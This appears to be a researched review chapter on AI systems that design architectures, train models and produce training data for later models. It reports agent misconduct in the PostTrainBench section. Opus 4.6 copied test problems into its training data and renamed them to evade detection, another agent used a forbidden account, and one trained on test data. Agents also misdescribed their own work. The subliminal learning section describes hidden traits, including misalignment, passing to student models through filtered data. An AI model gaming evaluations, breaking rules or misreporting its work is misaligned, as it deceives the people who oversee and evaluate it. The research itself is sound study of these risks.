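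If picking at random works nearly as well as a clever strategy, most of the options must be good. People had built the search spaces from operations that already worked, in arrangements borrowed from successful hand-made networks. White and colleagues note that the DARTS space holds about 10¹⁸ architectures but that their performance varies rather little. Much of the credit for the machine's designs therefore belongs to the people who chose the options. Search strategies are still useful in large, diverse spaces, where random search does badly, but an impressive result in a narrow space is weak evidence of a machine's ability to design.

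### Starting from school mathematics

The obvious response was to remove the human designs from the search space. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave their program, *AutoML-Zero*, 65 basic operations, mostly ones taught by the end of high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector. They deliberately left out derivatives and every machine-learning concept. Each algorithm had three short functions, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the answers. All three began empty.

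The program designed algorithms by evolution. It repeatedly took a random handful of algorithms from a population, copied the best, made a random change to the copy and deleted the oldest algorithm in the population. Nearly all the results were useless. For fitting a straight-line relationship, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable, and on harder tasks random search found nothing. To find the rare useful algorithms, the evolutionary search tested thousands a second on each processor core, using very small tasks.

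In one experiment, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight contributes to the error. Real and colleagues had restricted the operations to those that such a network needs and had used similar networks to produce the data, which made this result more likely. A later experiment used the full list of operations and real images. Its best algorithm distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search also rediscovered several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the input and combining weights from different stages of training.

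That is a remarkable result from random edits to an empty program, but it was far behind other work in the field. The search space could not express convolution, which Zoph and Le's search had started with. People also had to untangle the evolved code and retune its constants before they could use it on new tasks. Removing human knowledge made the search a fairer test of discovery but a much less useful way to get a good network.

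### What language models changed

A language model can avoid this trade-off. It can write an architecture as ordinary code, so nobody has to list the options in advance, and it was trained on much of the existing research, so the designs it proposes are far better than random edits.

The best-known system of this kind is ASI-Arch. Its developers announced it in July 2025 in a paper titled *AlphaGo moment for model architecture discovery*, which compared the system's designs to Move 37, a famously unexpected move by Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. The revised version, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), drops the comparisons to AlphaGo and Move 37 from its title and abstract, and reports 105 record-setting architectures instead of 106.

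ASI-Arch uses language-model agents to design neural networks with linear attention. Doubling the length of a text doubles the work of relating its words under linear attention, but quadruples it in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One agent proposes a change to an existing design, drawing on past results and notes from about 100 papers, and writes the code. A second trains the network and fixes bugs, and a third analyses the results for the next round. The score that guides the search combines training error, benchmark results and a language model's rating of the design's novelty and elegance, each counting for a third.

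The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. Xu and colleagues report that 1,350 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention model. They retested about 150 designs at 340 million weights, where 105 set records under their conditions, and then trained five at 1.3 billion. The best of the five averaged 52.01% across 14 benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor in the comparison, was 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

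Eight of the 14 benchmarks had guided the search, and the best network gained 1.52 points on those but only 0.25 on the six new ones. Random initialization and the order of the data can move a model of this size by two points or more on a single benchmark, so the 0.25 could easily be luck. One of the five finalists scored below Mamba2 overall. All five also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory, so a comparison with equal computing instead of equal data might erase the advantage. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the number of record-setting designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, but it would do so even if later designs were no better than earlier ones, because it counts every design above a fixed threshold.

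Better evidence comes from a test in which the system summed up what it had learned as design rules and applied them to three other families of network. All three improved, one by 2.05 points and the others by 0.35 and 0.14, so the agents had evidently found something that wasn't specific to DeltaNet. It is less clear whether what they found was new. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas behind the 105 best designs, it attributed 48.6% to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's own experiments and 6.6% to original invention, a share that most human papers might not exceed.

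The systems published in 2026 differ in how much they rely on the language model. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) relies on it most, using it to evolve complete architectures as code from scratch. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the language model designs a starting network and the search space around it, and a conventional search does the rest. This automates the design work that Li and Talwalkar's results had shown to be so important. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) relies on the language model least. It reports that language models struggle to write complex architectures that run, and that their proposals often stick to a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Its system extracts working modules from existing code and uses an algorithm to choose the broad direction, leaving only the details to the language model. If the paper is right about the training data, these systems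 may have reintroduced the human bias that AutoML-Zero tried to remove.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026), the direct successor to ASI-Arch, reports the same 1,773-round architecture search and adds searches for learning algorithms and for ways of cleaning training data. The data search raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, about four times the gain from the best architecture. Automation began with architecture, but this result suggests that it may bring larger gains elsewhere.

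### Why the searches did not build on themselves

Zoph and Le's controller proposed better networks as it received rewards during a search. But the controller itself was a small LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network designed by people, and the rewards never changed that design. The search also produced a recurrent cell that beat the LSTM at modelling language. Somebody could have put this cell into the controller and run the search again, but two years later ENAS still used an LSTM as its controller.

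Swapping in a better controller would probably have gained little, because nearly all the computing went into training candidates. A better controller could have helped only by needing fewer of them. The thousandfold improvement in the builder came from sharing weights, an idea that people came up with and the controller could not have proposed. DARTS then removed the controller, so there was no longer a builder network to redesign. AutoML-Zero had the most general search space. Some of the earlier work it grew out of, in the 1980s, tried to find programs that improve themselves, but Real and colleagues write that they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". Their evolved programs classified images and could not search for other programs.

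*ASI-Evolve* describes its results as a "closed loop for AI self-improvement", but the gap between builder and product is wider in the architecture search it reports than it was in 2016. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 designed models with at most 1.3 billion weights, which could not have done the same job. Closing the loop would require training a model as capable as o3 with one of the new architectures, having it design architectures in turn, and checking whether its designs were better. Training a leading model can cost over $100 million, whereas ASI-Arch used about 20,000 GPU-hours in all, or $59,000 at the H100 price above.

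## How does an AI agent build and train a model today?

An agent can now take on a whole training project with little more than a goal, a machine and a deadline. It picks the data, writes the training code, starts the runs, reads the results and decides when to stop. Much of this work consists of repeatedly changing something, training a model, checking the score and deciding whether to keep the change.

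### The simplest loop

In *autoresearch*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) reduced this loop to three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second contains a small language model and its training code, and the agent may change anything in it, from the layers to the learning rate. A person writes the third, which contains instructions in plain English. Each training run lasts five minutes on one GPU, so the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

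The score is the number of bits the model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. If L(c) is the score of code c, the agent replaces c with an edited version c′ only when

L(c′) < L(c)

and otherwise goes back to c. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, gives the rule for crashes: the agent tries a few repairs and then drops the idea. Fixing the time at five minutes keeps the comparisons fair, since a bigger network has to make up for its slower training. It also favours changes that pay off quickly on one particular chip, which may not be the ones that help in a long run.

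Karpathy tried the method on a somewhat larger scale. According to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), about 20 of roughly 700 changes helped, and still helped in a network twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The test on the deeper network matters because the rule also keeps changes that score well by luck. If none of the 700 changes had made any real difference and the scores had varied only by chance, about six would still have beaten every earlier score. Chance is much less likely to produce an 11% saving on a different network.

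Some agents don't always keep the experiment loop going. Latent Space relays a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran 118 experiments over more than 12 hours, while GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction to loop forever.

### Searching over whole programs

Keep-or-discard stores only one program, so it can get stuck. Suppose a larger batch size helps only with a higher learning rate, and either change alone makes the score worse. An agent that tries the changes one at a time will discard both. An evolutionary search like AutoML-Zero's avoids this by keeping a population of programs, including some that are not the best.

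Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a search of this kind. Google's language model, Gemini, writes the changes, and an automatic test scores the results. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because, as the two figures imply, the operation had taken up only about 5% of the training time.

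Here a model helped train its own successors, but it made the training cheaper rather than making Gemini better at improving programs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, aims to train a model to get better at that task. Its search uses four operations: draft a new program, improve one, debug one, or combine two to make a third. The developers trained a language model with 35 billion weights on these operations, rewarding it when its programs scored well, and then put it back into the search.

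They tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of past data-science competitions in which the agent has to build a predictive model. With the search software held fixed, training the language model raised the agent's average medal rate from 39.39% to 60.61%. A stronger version of the search software, which started with general lessons from experience, raised it further to 71.21%. The agent built only predictive models for competition data, and people ran the training that improved its language model.

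### One project from start to finish

In autoresearch, a person has already chosen the data, written working training code and decided how to score the model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves nearly all of that to the agent. For each project, the agent gets a small base model (one that has only been pretrained), a target benchmark, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours, but no starter code or training data.

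In one project, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The agent listed seven tasks, checked the time and the available chip, and tested the model before training it. The model solved none of 20 problems. The agent then searched the web for a public collection of programming exercises and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples, as in instruction tuning). The script used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It filtered out examples containing any of more than 70 telltale phrases from the test, because the rules prohibited training on the test questions.

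The agent then made the mistake of starting a run on 203,178 examples that could not finish within the budget. The run hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete and the progress display showed another nine hours remaining. An engineer who checked that display in the first ten minutes would have stopped the run.

With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. The trained model would not load because Gemma also handles images and needed a configuration file that was missing. The agent worked this out from the error message and downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems. Another run, on 30,000 examples, raised that to 37.3%, and the agent submitted the result after 9 hours and 20 minutes. Its calls to Claude had cost $4.62, and ten hours on the chip would cost about $30.

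### Scores against the developers' own versions

The full benchmark has 28 such projects, pairing four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion weights with seven tests. For comparison, Rank and colleagues scored the versions that the models' developers had post-trained themselves. The average gives each test a weight

wᵢ ∝ 1 / (dᵢ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the untrained models' score and dᵢ is the developers'. Closing half the gap therefore counts the same on a hard test as on an easy one. The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best at 27.9%, and *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 in its ordinary coding harness.

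| Test | Untrained | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 68.9 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 47.3 | 71.5 |
| Calling software tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 47.1 | 85.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 28.4 | 36.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 36.1 | 70.2 |
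| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 32.9 | 51.1 |

By this measure, Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the untrained models and the developers' versions, and Opus 4.8 closed 58%. This is fast progress, but the early gains were easy because the untrained models often had the knowledge and gave the answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed them a few solved examples, without any training, the average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%, which is two-thirds of Opus 4.6's gain. On the science test, Opus 4.6 raised the models' score from 8.5% to about the level of random guessing. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach an average score of about 30% mostly by teaching format and instruction-following, a level Opus 4.8 has only just passed, and thought that getting close to 50% would take harder methods.

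Agents do sometimes beat the developers on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% at calling software tools, compared with 67% for Google's version. However, Google was training a general assistant, while the agent was training for only one test. There is also reason to be suspicious of this agent, because in its tool-calling runs it trained on the test's own data for three of the four base models. Those data are online in a folder labelled "train". A language model checked every project for cheating, and any flagged project got the untrained model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can miss cheating.

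Opus 4.6 had the highest average score in March and also the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 projects. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent noted in its third hour that it was not allowed to use an OpenAI account to generate data, but did so in its seventh, after several failed runs. By then the rule was probably no longer in the text it could see. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no violations, so an agent can score well without cheating.

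### Adding human know-how

The ten-hour projects went wrong in ways familiar to experienced engineers. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried building those engineers' habits into the harness. Their software instructs the agent to check how the test presents its questions before preparing data, and to do a small trial run before a big one. It also supplies a reliable training program so the agent doesn't write its own. After each evaluation, the agent has to read 15 randomly chosen answers and decide whether the main failures come from the data, the training or the way the model is being run. It then records what it did and plans the next attempt.

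On PostTrainBench, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.21% to 26.94%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker agent, gained about twice as much, rising from 12.13% to 19.58%. Rank and colleagues had found that GPT-5.4's average varies by about 2.4 points between sets of runs, so the first gain could be partly luck. But GPT-5.4 also improved by 3.6 points in a different coding harness, and gains in all three tests are stronger evidence than the first alone.

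Yu and colleagues then removed the pieces one at a time, using a single base model. The full system scored 32.6%, and the plain agent, which had none of the pieces, scored 26.7%. The score fell to 24.0% without the evaluation instructions and to 24.1% without the record-keeping and planning. In both cases the agent's evaluation commands failed more than twice as often, partly because it lost track of which model it was meant to test. Removing the supplied training program lowered the score most, to 20.2%, well below the plain agent's. The other instructions seem to have relied on that program to put files in predictable places.

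So the agents often lacked ordinary working discipline, which people can easily write down for them. Newer models may need less such guidance. Opus 4.8 in a plain harness scores higher than GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess, although the two also differ in many other ways.

### Ten agents and one base model

A narrow test makes an agent's job easier, because the agent can ignore everything the test leaves out. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set agents the broader task of making an assistant that people would want to use. The agents were ten leading models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXSI and six Chinese companies. Each started from the same base model, an Nvidia Nemotron with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for any one piece of text. Each agent had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for calls to its own language model, the same as in the earlier cost example.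 The instructions were to build the strongest possible model, and they named no benchmark.

All ten agents produced a working assistant, using similar methods. They all began with supervised fine-tuning on public data. Six then added preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Four generated some of their own data and checked it automatically. GLM-5.3, for example, wrote answers to 14,949 mathematics problems and kept the correct ones.

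The agents spent much of their time on engineering. The base model had never learned to use the marker that ends a turn, so it kept generating text, and every agent had to fix this. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before it wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster than the standard one. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited in the queue for more than 30 hours. Step 5 Preview couldn't submit its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) because it had cancelled the job that produced it, and only checkpoints from completed jobs were eligible. People had to step in once, when the agents were reserving so much memory that chips sat idle.

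Huang and colleagues scored the results on 20 benchmarks. They expressed progress as

g = 100 × (s − b) / (d − b)

where s is the new model's score, b the base model's and d that of Nvidia's own post-trained version. They took the median of g over the 12 ability tests on which Nvidia's version led by more than ten points. GPT-6 Astra's model came first, at 76%, and Step 5 Preview's came last, at 32%.

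Using more compute did not lead to better models. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours and stopped after 12 hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test that Gemini had written. Two other agents used about 1,000 GPU-hours each, but people liked their models less than Gemini's. Each agent had only one run, so these results don't show that extra compute is useless, but the agents often failed to use it well.

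The human judges, at a conference and online, asked a question, read two anonymous answers side by side and voted. Huang and colleagues turned the votes into ratings, in which a model that leads by R points should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−R/400))

of the votes, or 64% for a lead of 100 points. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner, so the main ratings correct for length and formatting. With that correction, GPT-6 Astra's model was level with Nvidia's, at 1,095 to 1,094. Without it, Nvidia's led by 21 points. Nvidia's version also ran with its reasoning switched off, so the agent matched a version that was not at full strength. It is still an impressive result for six days of work by one agent.

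Benchmark scores matched voters' rankings only roughly. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model on long chains of reasoning, and the model scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition where Nvidia's scored 21.7%. But voters ranked Muse Spark's model eighth of the ten, partly because it sometimes used its entire text allowance on reasoning they couldn't see.

### Training on the votes

For the second stage, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its model, along with three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150. After a new round of voting, eight of the ten models had moved closer to Nvidia's in the corrected ratings, and the gap shrank by a median of 28 points across all ten.

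| Agent | Change in benchmark progress | Change in rating relative to Nvidia's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4 | +172 |
| Step 5 Preview | +1 | +98 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | −18 | +68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +11 | +6 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | +4 | −14 |

If every agent had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because all ten comparisons use the same reference, Nvidia's version, which joined the first round of voting only on its third day. If its first-round rating was too high by chance, all ten agents would seem to have improved. It is also unclear how much the votes contributed, because the agents also had extra time and computing, and no group of agents got those without the votes.

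DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's improvement is too large to be explained by luck. Its first model typically answered in 61 tokens (word fragments), which was often too short to be useful. The agent used the comparisons to identify this fault and fixed it, and its second model typically used 508 tokens. By the formula above, its expected share of votes against Nvidia's version rose from 23% to 45%. Other agents drew a cruder lesson from the same kind of data, and one concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. Five of the ten models wrote longer answers in the second round. Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before, so longer answers don't explain all the gains.

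GPT-6 Astra instead shortened its answers from 519 tokens to 305. Its corrected rating stayed level with Nvidia's, but its uncorrected rating fell from 21 points behind to 93 behind. In a short extra round that included questions with web search, Nvidia's version won 39 of their 65 contests and lost 18. The best agent has therefore caught up with Nvidia's engineers only if voters' liking for longer answers counts as a bias rather than a preference.

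The instructions had not mentioned safety, and some models became less safe. On StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, three of the first-stage models scored worse than the untrained base model. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model had been among the safest, at 2.6, but rose to 24.5 in the second stage, while voters came to like it better. It also stopped ending its answers in the format one science benchmark required, which accounts for much of its drop on benchmarks. Three other models became safer on StrongREJECT, so training on votes does not always make a model less safe, but when it does, an agent could not have detected the problem from the votes.

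### What agents do well, and what is still missing

Agents are already good at the parts of a project where they get quick, automatic feedback on whether they have succeeded. They find public datasets, write training code, read error messages and fix crashes. Only 6% of the 5,391 jobs in the first stage of RSI Arena failed. Some agents are careful without being told to be. GPT-6 Astra twice found benchmark questions in the training data, and both times it removed them and started again from the base model.

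Agents are worse at deciding how to use their time. Opus 4.5 used more than half its budget on a run that could not finish, and many other agents in PostTrainBench stopped hours early. The agents' own tests were often too narrow to show which checkpoint was best. They also rarely tried unusual methods. In PostTrainBench, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and only the Claude models tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Agents' accounts of their own work also need checking, because Huang and colleagues found errors in some of the agents' descriptions of their models, including the hardware they had used.

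All these projects are tiny next to a frontier training run. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys about 34 million GPU-hours.

| Project | GPU-hours | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| autoresearch, one experiment | 0.08 | Working training code, data, score and instructions |
| PostTrainBench, one project | up to 10 | A small pretrained model and a target test |
| RSI Arena, first stage | up to 1,000 | A larger pretrained model, a shared cluster and the final evaluation |

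Even an agent in RSI Arena had about one part in 34,000 of that computing. The bigger difference is that the agents could fail many times. Karpathy's agent threw away hundreds of experiments, and the agents in RSI Arena submitted 81 models in total to end up with ten. Nobody can run a $100 million job 700 times and keep the best 20 changes. Developers have to find improvements on small models and predict which will still work at full size, and doubling the depth of a small network is a mild test of such predictions. Both post-training experiments also began after pretraining, the most expensive stage, was over.

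An agent can still contribute to a frontier training run without managing it. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up one operation in Gemini's training that a computer could time and check, and Google's engineers put the faster version to use.

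## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

AI systems shape later ones mostly by supplying text for them to learn from, which takes no skill at designing networks or running training jobs. Developers use AI-generated text at every stage of training. One worry is that each generation of models loses something, like a photocopy of a photocopy. Experiments since 2025 have raised a second worry, that a model can pick up habits from text that shows no trace of them.

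### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger or more capable model. In the simplest version, the student trains on the teacher's answers as worked examples. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, initially solved 0.76% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.43%. Training on the written-out working of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview raised it to between 52% and 55%. The teachers' working helped much less on MATH, a harder test, where final answers alone took the student from 1% to 11% and the best teacher's working added only another five percentage points.

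A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the student can learn to match the whole list. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At one position in the text, it is

L = Σᵥ p_T(v) × [log p_T(v) − log p_S(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations matter.

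| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Student before training | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Student after some training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The loss reaches zero only when the student's list of probabilities matches the teacher's. The teacher's list carries more information than the single word "Canberra", because it also shows that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne. But if the teacher had put 0.80 on Sydney, the same training would have taught the student to do so too.

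A student trained only on its teacher's text can make mistakes once it writes something the teacher would not have written. To address this, on-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher supply its probabilities at each token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses a version that swaps the teacher and student in the loss formula, so the loss mainly penalises tokens that the student favours and the teacher doesn't. On-policy distillation is now common in post-training. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites about twenty recent papers on it, including one on Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2.

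### Exercises that models write and grade

A model can also learn from its own output if something removes the bad answers. In STaR, an early method that Liu and colleagues survey, a model writes out solutions to problems, software keeps those that reach the right answer, and the model trains on them. GLM-5.3 did much the same in RSI Arena. A later method, V-STaR, also uses the wrong solutions, to train a model that can recognise mistakes.

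DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, learned through a reinforcement-learning version of this. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, training makes each correct answer more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of 0.25. The average does the same job as the baseline b in Zoph and Le's controller.

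Many tasks have no correct answer that software can look up. For these tasks, developers used to have people compare pairs of answers for preference optimization. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead. It reads a question, two answers and often some written criteria, then picks one of the answers.

An AI judge is much cheaper than a person, but training on its choices magnifies its quirks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a theoretical result in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that repeated selection by a reward drives a model towards the highest-scoring answers until its output loses its variety. If a judge slightly overrates confident answers, a model trained on its choices will produce a great many of them. Letting a model judge itself is riskier still. Liu and colleagues note that models can make their own work worse when they try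 to correct it without outside evidence.

Models can also write training tasks. In Absolute Zero, a model invents reasoning tasks that a computer can check by running code. R-Zero alternately trains a Challenger, which sets problems, and a Solver, which answers them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes KITE, which generates a large bank of tasks and picks those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong labeller then supplies verified answers. Each round retrains the original base model on all the data collected so far, which prevents damage to one round's weights from carrying over into the next.

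Generated text can help with pretraining as well. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on different mixtures of web pages and generated text. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone had no such advantage, and generated textbooks alone did notably worse. The ordinary pages were unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from tidier text. Generators with more than about 8 billion weights did not reliably write better training text, which suggests that the benefit had little to do with learning from a more capable model.

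### Model collapse

The best-known warning about training on generated data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). It describes model collapse, a process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. Models first lose information about rare cases, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has little variety.

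Information is lost mainly because every training set is finite. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 2,000, and a model learns from 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%. If the fact is missing and the next model learns only from this model's output, the next model cannot recover it.

The bell curve, or Gaussian, shows the same loss in a form simple enough to calculate. Draw n numbers from a Gaussian with variance σ², fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n fresh numbers from the new one, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting, estimates the variance as

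s² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the sample. The points lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the estimate tends to be too small:

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

Each refit shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after g generations it is (1 − 1/n)ᵍ times the original. With n = 100, the expected variance is 99% of the original after one generation, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

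Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero. To see why, suppose each refit multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. The average factor is 1, but an increase followed by a decrease multiplies the variance by 0.75, and a long series of refits leaves almost nothing. The mean also drifts. After 100 generations with n = 100, its expected squared distance from the true mean equals the original variance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the total error in the theorem grows without limit because of this drift, not because rare cases are lost.

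Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. Later models were worse at predicting real text. The decline was small when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data.

That last result pointed to the main reply, that developers can keep their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive small language models from scratch on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories rose. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. In a simple linear model, replacement adds the same amount of error every generation, so 100 generations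 add 100 times that amount. With accumulation, generation i adds at most about 1/i² of that amount, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times it.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026), the latest result, covers the harder case in which nobody can tell real data from generated data. It returns to the Gaussian but keeps all the old numbers and mixes real and generated ones in each new batch. If the process starts with 100 real numbers, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, even if every later number is generated. If each batch contains some fixed share of real numbers, however small, the fitted curve converges to the true one. Convergence slows once more than half of each batch is generated, so it may take a very long time.

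Other theory is less encouraging. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) builds on a finding called strong model collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data stops the error from falling below a certain level, however much data is added. The synthetic data there comes from a source with its own errors, whereas Turgeman and Tirer's generator improves along with the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of "collapse" in 28 papers, and an error that rises and then levels off counts as collapse under only some of them. Bounded error is not enough for a company that wants each model to beat the last.

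Evidence from real models is mixed. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from training on rephrased text, but training on mixtures that included invented textbooks produced patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts. Models can also lose rare cases even when their average error looks fine. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on accumulated data, the generators still produced varied faces but seemed to have stopped drawing glasses.

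The other remedy is to check the output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) observes that recognising a good example is easier than producing one, and reports that even imperfect checkers can prevent collapse in models that summarise news or do matrix calculations. Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Its output degenerated without a filter, but when a filter removed poor images, its digits ended up about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images.

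### Habits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also inherit traits its developers never meant to pass on, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. A student trained on the remaining numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal unusually often. They also found the effect with misaligned teachers, and with computer code and written reasoning in place of numbers.

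van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with new traits and models. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number sequences, of which 10,000 went into training after filtering. A control student learned from numbers by the same model without the special instruction. With the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B, the control mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. Reading the data would hardly have revealed this. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

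The effect is uneven, though. Ministral-8B showed almost none of it, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and adding a fixed list to them, called a steering vector, shifts its behaviour. Instructing the teacher to love owls acts much like adding such a vector, and slightly changes which random numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same internal layout can best imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also changes what it writes about animals. When Blank and colleagues undid the student's shift along the direction of this vector, more than half of the trait disappeared. A model with a different internal layout represents owls differently, so the same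 numbers should affect it much less.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set (LoRA). The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the opening instructions matched those from its training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so it doesn't strictly require LoRA.

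Tang and colleagues also tested pairs of models that had less and less in common. They measured how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the target animal, and how much that probability typically rose in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among those (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
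| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

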